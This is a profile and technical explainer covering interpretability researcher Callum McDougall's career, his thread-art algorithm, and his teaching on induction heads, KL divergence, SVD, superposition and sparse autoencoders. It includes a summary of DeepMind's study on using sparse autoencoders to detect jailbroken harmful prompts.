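# Callum McDougall's website and interpretability tutorials

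## Who is Callum McDougall, and what does he publish on his own site and on LessWrong?

Callum McDougall is an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind and the founder of ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a London programme that trains engineers for technical work on AI safety. He publishes technical writing and mathematical art on his personal site, perfectlynormal.co.uk. Most of his other writing is on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers read, where he posts as CallumMcDougall. Much of it is teaching material, including illustrated guides, coding exercises and a series of monthly puzzles.

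### Career

McDougall studied maths at Cambridge and came to AI safety from finance. In the bio beside *Timeline*, a history of his art on an earlier website, he wrote (apparently in 2021) that he was about to start as a quantitative trader at Jane Street. He later attended MLAB2, the second run of a machine learning bootcamp by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In a LessWrong comment, he recalled quitting his job after the bootcamp to work on alignment full time, although he was not yet ready to apply for full-time posts. He had tried some alignment research before, but little of it made an impression on him. By his account, his alternative to interpretability was a career in finance, not other safety work.

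ARENA came next, and its first run had five full-time participants. That run probably took place in late 2022, since McDougall described it in about autumn 2023 as roughly a year old. In 2023, after running a later cohort, he joined Neel Nanda's interpretability stream at MATS, a mentored research programme in AI alignment then called SERI MATS. His Effective Altruism Forum profile lists about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team, followed by his current job at DeepMind, and still gives his title as director of ARENA. The profile does not date either research job, but he had probably joined DeepMind by 26 March 2025, when a progress update from the company's interpretability team appeared on his LessWrong account.

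### The ideas behind the work

McDougall works in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's weights and internal values to work out which algorithms it runs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has traditionally aimed to break a model into components that people can interpret, then describe how those components interact to produce behaviour.

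These models are mostly transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the vector at every position and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. McDougall writes in *Induction heads* that one combination of a head's weights determines which tokens it draws from, and another determines what it moves. Heads form a circuit when one's output feeds another and together they carry out an identifiable computation. An induction head, for example, continues a repeated pattern. If an unfamiliar first name and surname have appeared once, it predicts the surname when the first name appears again.

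A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. One of McDougall's examples activates on code for Django, a web framework, and strongly predicts the token "django". Many researchers think networks store more features than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the classic evidence for superposition and argues that a network's own neurons are mostly legible.

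### What the site holds

The site did not load in early December 2026, so this inventory rests on what McDougall has written about it elsewhere.

McDougall wrote two versions of his guide to induction heads. The one on LessWrong is slightly shorter and concentrates on intuitions. The one on his own site has the same material plus the mathematical details and some guidance on how to reverse-engineer the circuit in a real model. It is the only technical explainer that is definitely on his site. His others are on LessWrong, and it is unclear whether his site has copies.

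The rest of the website's known content is art. McDougall makes portraits and pictures of animals by winding thread between hooks around the rim of an old bicycle wheel, following instructions from a program he wrote. In *Computational Thread Art*, he refers readers to his website for the pieces, a "digital art" section and a timeline of how he makes them. He says he also posted the article on his personal blog. The earlier art site has a timeline too, so some of these pages may have started there.

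The article is a good example of how he explains things. He starts with a simple version of the algorithm and introduces most of the complications only when that version fails.

The simple version starts from a black-and-white photograph and gives every pixel a number, with 0 for white and 1 for black. The program generates a batch of random straight lines across the picture and draws the one with the highest average pixel value, which is the darkest. It then lowers every pixel on that line slightly to account for the thread it has drawn. The next batch of lines starts where the last line finished. If one line averages 0.8 and another 0.6, the program draws the first, but each pass through that area lowers its average, so the program eventually draws the second. The picture's gradients build up over a few thousand threads.

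This worked surprisingly well on the first portrait he tried, of his mother, but badly on harder images. With a still from *The Shining*, the program drew lines across the whites of the eyes. McDougall therefore added a penalty for putting too many lines through one area, and a weight on each pixel for how much accuracy matters there. The weight can differ between pixels that still need thread and pixels that already have too much, which let him keep lines off the whites of the eyes.

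McDougall made his first working piece, a letter A, in July 2019, but had no realistic full-colour method until March 2021. One failed attempt treated threads as partly transparent, so that overlapping threads mixed into new colours. The results looked good on a screen, but real thread is opaque, and when he redrew a *Mona Lisa* with solid threads in January 2021, he could hardly believe it was the same image. The see-through pictures became the digital art. Another attempt subtracted colour from each pixel's red, green and blue values, but no version could draw both black and white lines, because it always favoured one over the other.

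Dithering the picture first finally worked. Floyd–Steinberg dithering is a standard way to imitate smooth shading with only a few colours. The program takes one pixel at a time, rounds it to the nearest colour in its palette, and adds the rounding error to the neighbouring pixels. With a black-and-white palette and brightness from 0 to 255, a grey pixel of 100 rounds down to black. The program divides the missing 100 among the pixel's neighbours, which makes some of them round up to white, so the patch still looks grey from a distance. In colour, "nearest" means the smallest straight-line distance between red-green-blue values. Dithering produces one two-tone image for each thread colour, and the original black-and-white algorithm can handle each of these without changes.

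The order of the threads still matters, because a colour wound entirely last would hide everything beneath it. McDougall therefore winds a fraction of each colour in turn. Within each colour, he reverses the order in which the program found the lines, so that the first ones, which usually fit best, go on last. The first physical piece made this way, a stag, took just over 10,000 threads and about 20 hours of winding.

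He is also candid about his mistakes. His early code took about six hours per picture. About a month later he learned to use a faster summing function and to store coordinates instead of recomputing them, which cut the time to under ten seconds. The article links to a notebook where readers can run the method.

### The LessWrong account

Readers need no background to follow McDougall's thread art, but they need quite a lot for his forum posts on interpretability. He wrote the induction heads guide for people who already understand a transformer's structure and know the core ideas of Anthropic's mathematical framework for transformer circuits. He matched the guide's notation to TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and editing a transformer's activations, because he hoped the library's users would read it.

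McDougall's early published work is mostly solo. *Explanations for KL divergence* (2026), a retelling on another writer's site, dates his post *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* to 2022. The post is about a standard measure of how far a probability model is from the truth. The induction heads guide was up by January 2023, when other forum users were already linking to it. In the second half of 2023 he ran a series of interpretability challenges, in which readers had to work out how a small model did a single task, such as sorting a list or finding the first character that appears only once. Entrants had a month, and he credited the best solution when the next puzzle came out. He later played down the competition and gave hints during the month to make the problems accessible to more people.

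After that the mix changed. McDougall's forum profile lists twenty posts between 7 November 2023 and 27 February 2026, which sort as follows.

| Kind of post | Nov 2023 to Dec 2024 | Jan 2025 to Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises, puzzles, tools and notes on teaching | 4 | 1 |
| Calls for ARENA applicants | 2 | 4 |
| Joint research reports and releases | 1 | 6 |
| April Fools' posts | 1 | 1 |

None of the twenty posts is a solo explainer like those from 2022. The closest are the exercises on sparse autoencoders (a tool for pulling features out of activations) from 29 November 2023 and the Caesar cipher puzzle from 1 January 2024. By 2025 the posts were typically calls for applicants, with one each in January, June and September, or reports with several authors, four of which appeared in December. McDougall was still writing lessons, since the newest post on the list announces eight new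 ARENA exercise sets, but by then they were going into the course.

His change of job probably explains a good part of this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and five other colleagues, describes how DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Lindsey reports a similar turn at Anthropic towards safety work that is useful in the near or medium term. The induction heads guide belongs to the older programme, in which explaining one circuit completely was close to being the goal. Because the 2025 post has eight authors, it is weaker evidence of McDougall's own views than a post he wrote alone.

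The two jokes are *A Selection of Randomly Selected SAE Features*, from 1 April 2024, and *New Cause Area Proposal*, from 1 April 2025. The first came out a day after he announced SAE-VIS, a serious tool for visualising sparse autoencoder features. The second uses the vocabulary of effective altruism, whose adherents look for neglected "cause areas" to fund. Readers' votes on LessWrong gave the two posts 109 and 110 points, more than all but two of the other eighteen, while the Caesar cipher puzzle got 17. Votes on the forum are evidently a poor guide to how much work a post involves for readers or how much they learn from it.

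### What forum readers add

McDougall wrote in the induction heads guide that he was not sure it would work as a stand-alone explanation, and he asked for feedback. A beginner replied on the forum that it did work, and that it gave them a feel for how heads combine that they had not got from the single summary diagram. Another reader pointed out a mislabelled circuit, which he fixed. A third asked why one diagram seemed to put a head's query and value at the same position. McDougall gave the correct positions and asked which diagram the reader meant.

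Below the thread art article, a reader asked McDougall why he had not used multi-colour dithering. He said he had not come across it but doubted it would help much, because he could already blur the dithered images without changing the result. When asked how thick the pieces get, he said about a centimetre, which meant he had to raise the arm of his homemade thread-winding machine every hour or so to stop it snagging.

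One commenter worried that ARENA's graduates might end up making AI more capable instead of safer. McDougall upvoted the criticism and conceded that his post should have discussed the risk better, but he also pointed out that the programme selected strongly for people already familiar with alignment. He said he would change his mind if he found, a year or more later, that a nontrivial fraction of participants were working on capabilities, which he thought very unlikely.

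*Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* has drawn the most mathematical discussion of the three posts. In the comments, one reader gave an intuition for why the measure is asymmetric. A one-peaked model fits two-peaked data badly because it misses a whole class of events, while a two-peaked model of one-peaked data does much less harm. Another reader animated the post's casino example. *Resources*, the reading list of an independent online mini-course, recommends the post alongside textbooks by Edwin Jaynes and David MacKay.

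However, an error that two readers pointed out in the third part of the post is still in the LessWrong version. McDougall wrote that minimising cross-entropy (a model's average surprise on real data) is equivalent to maximising the KL divergence, when it is equivalent to minimising it. *Explanations for KL divergence* states this correctly but has a sign error in its first part, where McDougall's original is correct.

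## How do his explainers teach induction heads, KL divergence and matrix decomposition?

In *Induction heads—illustrated*, McDougall builds a diagram of one circuit piece by piece. His posts on KL divergence and singular value decomposition (a way to split a matrix into simpler parts) each describe one formula in seven ways.

### The induction circuit

McDougall's guide uses one matrix for how an attention head chooses which tokens to read from and another for how it moves information from them.

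If v_i is the residual stream vector at position i, the head multiplies v_i by a weight matrix W_Q to get a query, and each earlier position's vector v_j by W_K to get a key. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, v_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ v_j. Only the product of the two matrices matters, so McDougall treats it as a single matrix, W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ, called the QK circuit. The higher the score, the more position i attends to position j. W_V then reads from the attended position and W_O writes to the current one. Their product, W_OV = W_V W_O, is the OV circuit, and the vector that arrives at position i is v_jᵀ W_OV.

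McDougall follows TransformerLens in writing the vector to the left of the matrix, while Anthropic's paper writes it to the right, so the same products appear in a different order. Anthropic's "QK circuit" also includes the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors. McDougall calls that larger product the "full QK circuit".

Suppose a model is given the text "Mary Quill ran. Mary", where each word is one token. If the name never appeared in the training data, the model can predict "Quill" only from the text itself. A head that only looked for earlier copies of the current token would find the first "Mary" and copy "Mary" again. The model needs the token after it, "Quill", but the vector at "Quill" starts out with no information about "Mary".

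A first-layer head supplies that information. At "Quill", it attends to the previous token, using position alone, and copies "Mary" across. The vector at "Quill" then records both its own token and the one before it. At the second "Mary", a second-layer head produces a query that matches any position whose recorded previous token is "Mary". It therefore attends to "Quill" and copies it to the current position, which makes "Quill" more probable as the next token.

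McDougall calls this K-composition, because the second head builds its key from the first head's output. When the second head scores "Quill", one term of the score is

v_Maryᵀ · W_QK (second head) · W_OVᵀ (first head) · v_Mary

In a working circuit, this term is large when the two tokens are the same and small when they differ, whatever the tokens are, so the circuit works on unfamiliar names. It needs two layers, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one-layer models have no induction heads.

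Q-composition gives the same prediction in a different way. Here, the first-layer head at the second "Mary" attends to the first "Mary" and copies its position. The second-layer head builds its query from that position and attends one position later, to "Quill". McDougall describes this one-position shift as a rotation. Models often encode position as a set of waves, and moving one position along the text turns each wave by a fixed angle.

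He thinks these heads form less easily, because the model has to move positions between tokens and do arithmetic on them. Whether they form also depends on the architecture. One TransformerLens setting adds positional information only to the queries and keys, not to the residual stream, so the first head has no position to copy. McDougall thought a model might be able to work out the positions itself, but knew of no evidence that any had formed induction heads this way. Many current models probably have the same problem, because they use rotary embeddings, which also act directly on queries and keys.

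### From the diagram to a real model

The fuller version of the guide, on McDougall's own site, also covers how to find the circuit in a real model. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a chapter for a university course, recommends the walkthrough for its visuals and for including "all of the underlying math", a description that fits the site's version better.

Researchers usually start looking for induction heads with random text, which prevents the model from relying on grammar or meaning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses TransformerLens to run a model on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. For each token in the second half, it measures how much attention a head pays to the token that followed that token's first appearance. This score runs from 0 to 1. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top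 scores between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head.

A high score shows what a head does on random text, but not how. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post from March 2023, argues that people often confuse the behaviour with the mechanism. They describe the two-head circuit from toy models, then credit "induction heads" with much of what large models do, although researchers identify the heads in large models only by their behaviour. McDougall's introduction does the same. The post adds that the mechanism needs at least two heads but can involve more. Some induction heads match prefixes longer than one token, and even two-layer models use extra paths whose function is unclear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, agrees that the mechanism is more complex in larger models but finds that the core principle is the same.

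One of McDougall's readers said a few minutes with the first diagram were enough to follow the algorithm, and that it finally explained why GPT is so good at repetition. Another asked whether a head should have only one function. McDougall said it could have several, either in separate parts of the vector space or overlapping through superposition. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, later found a clear example in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, a head that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and attends from each line break to an earlier one.

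A related question is how the vector at "Quill" can hold two tokens at once. Another forum post, *How do induction heads actually work in transformers*, suggests that "Quill" fills only part of the available space and that a compressed copy of "Mary" goes into the rest.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

McDougall wrote in the guide that induction heads might be the mechanism for "the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn from its prompt without any change to its weights. The hypothesis comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads and most in-context learning appeared together, in a narrow window between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that shifted this timing, it shifted for both.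 But they called their case circumstantial, and for large models they rated the evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning as only correlational.

Much of the later disagreement arises because researchers measure in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt gave models ten worked examples of a task and checked whether they could do the next one, which is what most researchers now mean by in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt also compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. Adding that encoding to a model can make it do the task without examples.

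Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Because some heads score highly on both measures, the researchers switched off induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as switching off random heads. Switching off function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads badly hurt the models' accuracy. On the 2022 measure, though, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, by a margin that shrank with size. McDougall's sentence still has some support under the original definition, but it is probably wrong about learning from examples.

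Induction heads might still help models develop other forms of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and never the other way round. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained without any reward for predicting tokens that an induction circuit could predict. These models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. This is evidence against the idea, although the few remaining induction heads may have been enough.

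Induction heads matter most when the answer is already in the prompt. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching them all off reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), which uses questions about a supplied passage, correct answers were less probable with five induction heads switched off than with five random heads switched off.

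In-context learning also depends on parts of the model other than these heads. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) from the top induction head's layer reduced in-context learning at least about as much as removing the head itself. In the smallest model, it fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

Researchers have also found kinds of copying that McDougall's diagram leaves out. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words. Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers took a head's output from just before the word's second appearance in one prompt and inserted it into a prompt where the word had not appeared. They then checked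 whether this made "ax" more probable after "w". If it did, the head was probably carrying the whole word, since a head that copied only the next token would have carried just "w".

Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translating and at matching synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying word for word. Removing token heads stopped it from copying nonsense, but it could still copy English words. When asked to repeat whole sentences, it paraphrased them, for example turning "in many cases" into "many times". The results for another model, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

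Luger and colleagues found looser matching in Claude Haiku 3.5. Induction heads in its early layers often copy literally, while those in its middle layers can match words across languages, antonyms, or family terms such as aunt and uncle. One head matches rhymes, so when a line of verse ends in "gleam", the head attends to the line break after an earlier "dream" and predicts another line break. Only the QK circuit matches more loosely, while the OV circuit copies as it does in literal induction. McDougall's division of a head into two matrices therefore still describes these heads well, though his example of exact repetition covers only the simplest case.

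A head can also copy something abstract. Feucht and colleagues took the output of concept heads while a model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

McDougall's example also contains only one earlier "Mary". Saanum (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times. In one layer, one induction head attended most to the most recent repetition, another attended most to the first, and a third attended to the repetitions about equally.

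### KL divergence

For a model Q and true probabilities P, the KL divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over every outcome x, where p(x) is the true probability and q(x) is the model's. *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* gives seven readings of the formula, two of which share a number. A large value means that:

- reality will surprise you much more than it would if you knew P (expected surprise)
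- you can expect strong evidence for P over Q when P is true (hypothesis testing)
- Q is a poor model for data that comes from P (maximum likelihood)
- a code designed for Q wastes many bits on messages from P (suboptimal coding)
- you can win a lot from a casino that sets its odds by Q when the truth is P (beating the house)
- you can win a lot from a lottery where ticket sales follow Q and winning numbers follow P (gaming the lottery)
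- P is far from Q on a scale built from entropy (Bregman divergence)

McDougall opens the post with a summary of the interpretations, which he guesses might provide more than half of the post's value. He thinks the coding interpretation may be the most mathematically elegant, but that expected surprise is closest to the true intuition.

He defines the surprise of an outcome with probability p as −ln p. This formula follows, up to a constant multiple, from three requirements: a certain event has no surprise, a rarer event is more surprising, and the surprises of independent events add up. If you believe Q when P is true, your average surprise is −Σ p(x) ln q(x). Someone who knew P would average −Σ p(x) ln p(x). The KL divergence is the first average minus the second.

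McDougall illustrates the measure's asymmetry in a footnote with P = (0.1, 0.9) and Q = (0.01, 0.99). He does not work out the values, but they are easy to calculate:

D(P‖Q) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144

D(Q‖P) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.1) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9) ≈ −0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If P is true, an outcome that Q rates at 1% happens 10% of the time. If Q is true, no outcome is as surprising to someone who believes P. McDougall calls the first value "very large", but it is only about twice the second. One commenter asked for worked examples, and this pair would have made a good one.

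In the casino interpretation, a fair casino pays 1/p(x) times your stake on outcome x, so no bet makes a profit on average. A casino that wrongly believes Q pays 1/q(x) instead. You split a dollar across the outcomes and try to maximise the expected logarithm of your winnings, because wealth multiplies from one round to the next. The best strategy is to bet a fraction p(x) of the dollar on each outcome x, whatever the odds, and your expected log winnings are then D(P‖Q).

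With McDougall's pair, the house pays 100 times the stake on the rare outcome and about 1.01 times on the common one. You split a dollar, betting 10 cents on the rare outcome and 90 cents on the common one. One time in ten you end up with $10, and otherwise with about 91 cents. Over many rounds, your money grows by about 15.5% a round. If Q is the truth and the house believes P, it grows by at most about 7.4% a round. The lottery works similarly, except that your profit comes from other players' habits, because winners share the pot and numbers that few people choose pay more.

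McDougall was least sure of the reading of KL divergence as a Bregman divergence. A Bregman divergence measures how far a convex (upward-bending) function lies, at one point, above its tangent line drawn at another. Using squared length as the function gives squared distance, and using negative entropy gives KL divergence. He wrote that the idea was "still not fully illuminating to me", and told a commenter that he had taken a 16-lecture course on convex optimisation and skipped the exam questions on it. Another reader suggested thinking of KL divergence as a squared distance, since it obeys a kind of Pythagorean theorem. That is probably an easier place to start, because squared distance is the simplest Bregman divergence.

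### Singular value decomposition

The sequel, *Six and a half intuitions for SVD*, explains singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as M = U S Vᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and S is diagonal, with non-negative entries called singular values that run from largest to smallest. McDougall prefers to write this as a sum, M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. For attention heads, it is most useful to treat each v as an input direction and each u as the matching output direction. The matrix measures how much of its input lies along v, multiplies that by σ, and writes the result along u. (In TransformerLens notation, with the vector on the left, u and v swap roles.) For an OV circuit, this gives a list of what the head reads and what it writes in response. If a singular value is zero, the head discards whatever lies along that input direction. Cutting the sum off after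 a few terms gives the best approximation with that many terms, which helps because these matrices are large but have low rank. In GPT-2 small, for example, a head's QK matrix is 768 by 768, but 64 terms describe it completely. In a long critical comment below the post, a reader points out that the method always returns an answer, even when it doesn't suit the problem, so a neat list of directions does not prove that the model uses them.

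## What does he teach about superposition, and how have his team's views of sparse autoencoders changed?

Singular value decomposition gives at most as many directions as a matrix has dimensions, and they are always perpendicular. It therefore can't give every feature its own direction if a network stores more features than it has dimensions. McDougall's exercises on superposition and sparse autoencoders, which he published in November 2023 and expanded in October 2024, cover this case, starting with a network small enough to draw.

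### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) designed the network for *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from Anthropic. It squeezes a list x of feature values into a shorter list h, then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants called biases. Column W_i of the matrix is the direction that represents feature i. In the synthetic data, feature i is zero with probability S_i, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the feature's importance. McDougall told a reader that importance is roughly how much a feature reduces the loss when it is present, which is separate from how often it is present.

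Suppose there are five features and h has two dimensions. If the features are usually active, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. As the features become sparser, the model starts to store more of them, at first in opposite pairs. These pairs add little error, because an active feature only pushes its partner's output below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Two dimensions have room for only two opposite pairs, so to store all five features, the model can arrange them as a pentagon.

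A feature's dimensionality is the share of a dimension it gets to itself:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a direction to itself scores 1, and one in an opposite pair scores 1/2. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each feature has two neighbours 72° away (cosine 0.309) and two others 144° away (cosine −0.809), so

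D = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1 / 2.5 = 2/5

Five features at 2/5 each use up exactly two dimensions.

If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are 0, the output before the bias is 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two, which the ReLU sets to 0. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours to 0 as well, but reduces feature 1 to 0.69. The total squared error still falls from about 0.19 to 0.10. A model that stored only two features would have an average error of 0.6 here, because it would miss the active feature completely three times out of five. Longer vectors can restore some of the lost signal. If they are 20% longer and the bias is −0.45, a value of 1 comes back as 1, but a value of 0.5 comes back as 0.28.

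The pentagon only pays if features are rarely active together. With unit vectors and a bias of −0.31, these are the outputs when every active feature has the value 1:

| Active features | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When neighbouring features are active together, they happen to correct each other's errors. But when features 1 and 3 are active, both disappear from the output and feature 2 appears, although it is inactive. When all five are active, their vectors cancel out. Among inputs with any active feature, only about 2% have more than one if each feature is independently active 1% of the time, compared with about 84% if each is active half the time.

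McDougall's exercises also cover features that tend to occur together or apart. He says most features in real models are anticorrelated because any one text contains only a few of them, and this is the condition superposition needs. However, Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

### Recovering the features

A sparse autoencoder tries to work out the five features from the two numbers in h. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

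f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i

The entries of f, called latents, outnumber the entries of h. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises latent activity. Without the activity penalty, any few directions that covered the plane would work as well as the pentagon's five. The penalty favours the pentagon's directions because it is smallest when a point along one of them is represented by a single latent that points the same way. Researchers usually keep the columns of W_dec at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

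Some latents die during training. If a latent's input to the ReLU is negative for every data point, its output is always zero. Its gradient, which training uses to adjust its weights, is also zero, so it cannot recover by itself. If an autoencoder has five latents and five features to find, one dead latent leaves it with too few. Resampling fixes this by giving new weights to latents that have been inactive for a while, usually aimed at inputs that the autoencoder still reconstructs badly. McDougall's exercises include an animation of several autoencoders training side by side, with resampled latents in red. Each autoencoder eventually finds all five features.

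Sparse autoencoders have done much worse on harder tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also used synthetic data with known features, and three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance in the activations. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

In a real language model, nobody has a list of true features to compare with. McDougall's main example is the Django feature, a latent that activates on an opening bracket and quotation mark. He told a reader that it probably reduces the model's loss a lot, because its prediction of "django" is very often correct when it is strongly active. He thought the latent listed before it was less useful, since it often raised the probability of a wrong token, though other latents might offset this. The 2024 expansion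 covers real models in much more depth, including how to trace connections between latents. McDougall recommends that most people start there, with a short version of the toy model, and skip the longer theoretical set.

### Visualising and scoring autoencoders

SAE-VIS, which McDougall released in March 2024, helps people judge latents by eye. It shows the text that activates a latent and how the latent affects the model's predictions on that text, but it does not score the autoencoder as a whole.

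SAEBench, a benchmark released in December 2024, scores autoencoders on eight tests (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025, *SAEBench*). McDougall is one of the paper's fifteen authors and helped implement the automated interpretability test.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when reconstructed activations replace the real ones |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent, then use the description to predict where it is active |
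| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent has gaps because more specific latents have taken over some of its cases |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, but not another, such as its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but leaves other knowledge intact |
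| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's latents leaves other concepts alone |

Absorption is a side effect of the sparsity penalty. Everything red is coloured, so a red object should activate both a "red" latent and a "colour" latent. But the penalty is lower if the autoencoder learns "red" and "any colour except red", because then only one is active at a time. The second latent looks like a colour detector but, for no obvious reason, doesn't activate on red objects.

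Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 autoencoders of seven types. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual measure of progress, did not reliably lead to better results on practical tests. Matryoshka autoencoders scored slightly worse on that measure but did best on five of the eight tests at typical sparsity levels. These autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own, which helps keep general features intact. On several tasks, though, simpler methods beat autoencoders.

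### The harmful-intent test

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether these could help with a task that mattered for other reasons. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al.) reported the results in March 2025. McDougall is one of the paper's eight authors, but Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Arthur Conmy wrote the section on the main experiment.

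The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, even when a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safety training) disguised it. The team had 4,046 training examples and tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

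The baseline was a linear probe, which scores a prompt with a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's activations. The team compared it with a probe that could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's latents. They expected the second probe to generalise better because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

Instead, the linear probe did better, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. It took about twenty latents to fit the training data, since a single one could not. Those twenty also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data, which McDougall worked on with Smith and Conmy, closed only about half the gap.

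The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The score fell by only about 0.001 on the training data, but by 0.048 on the new prompts. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that mattered for generalisation.

Autoencoders did help clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that fixing such problems also helped the linear probe, which made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple methods when they looked for spurious correlations and poor-quality data. The two studies are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

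The DeepMind team called its probing results "disheartening", but did not think they justified a change of direction by themselves. Other groups had also found that autoencoders did badly at probing, unlearning and steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations). Given the combined evidence, the team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on autoencoders. It suspected that the field had over-invested in them, though it did not think they were useless.

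Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and another author of SAEBench, objected that the experiment did not test the main claims about autoencoders. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He also thought some of the evidence should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole, because a linear probe used only as a classifier does not explain anything.

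A member of the team replied that the decision rested on all the evidence, including the shortage of convincing successes and known flaws such as absorption. The size of the gap mattered too. Either harmful intent was not one of the model's own concepts, or the autoencoders had failed to find it. Marks is probably right about this experiment, and the team wrote in the post that they had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should win. His objection is weaker against the broader decision, which also depended on the other failures.

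### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this reasoning to all of the team's research. It recommends choosing a real goal for AI safety, finding a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first. In hindsight, the team thought it had learned little from months of improving reconstruction, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible.

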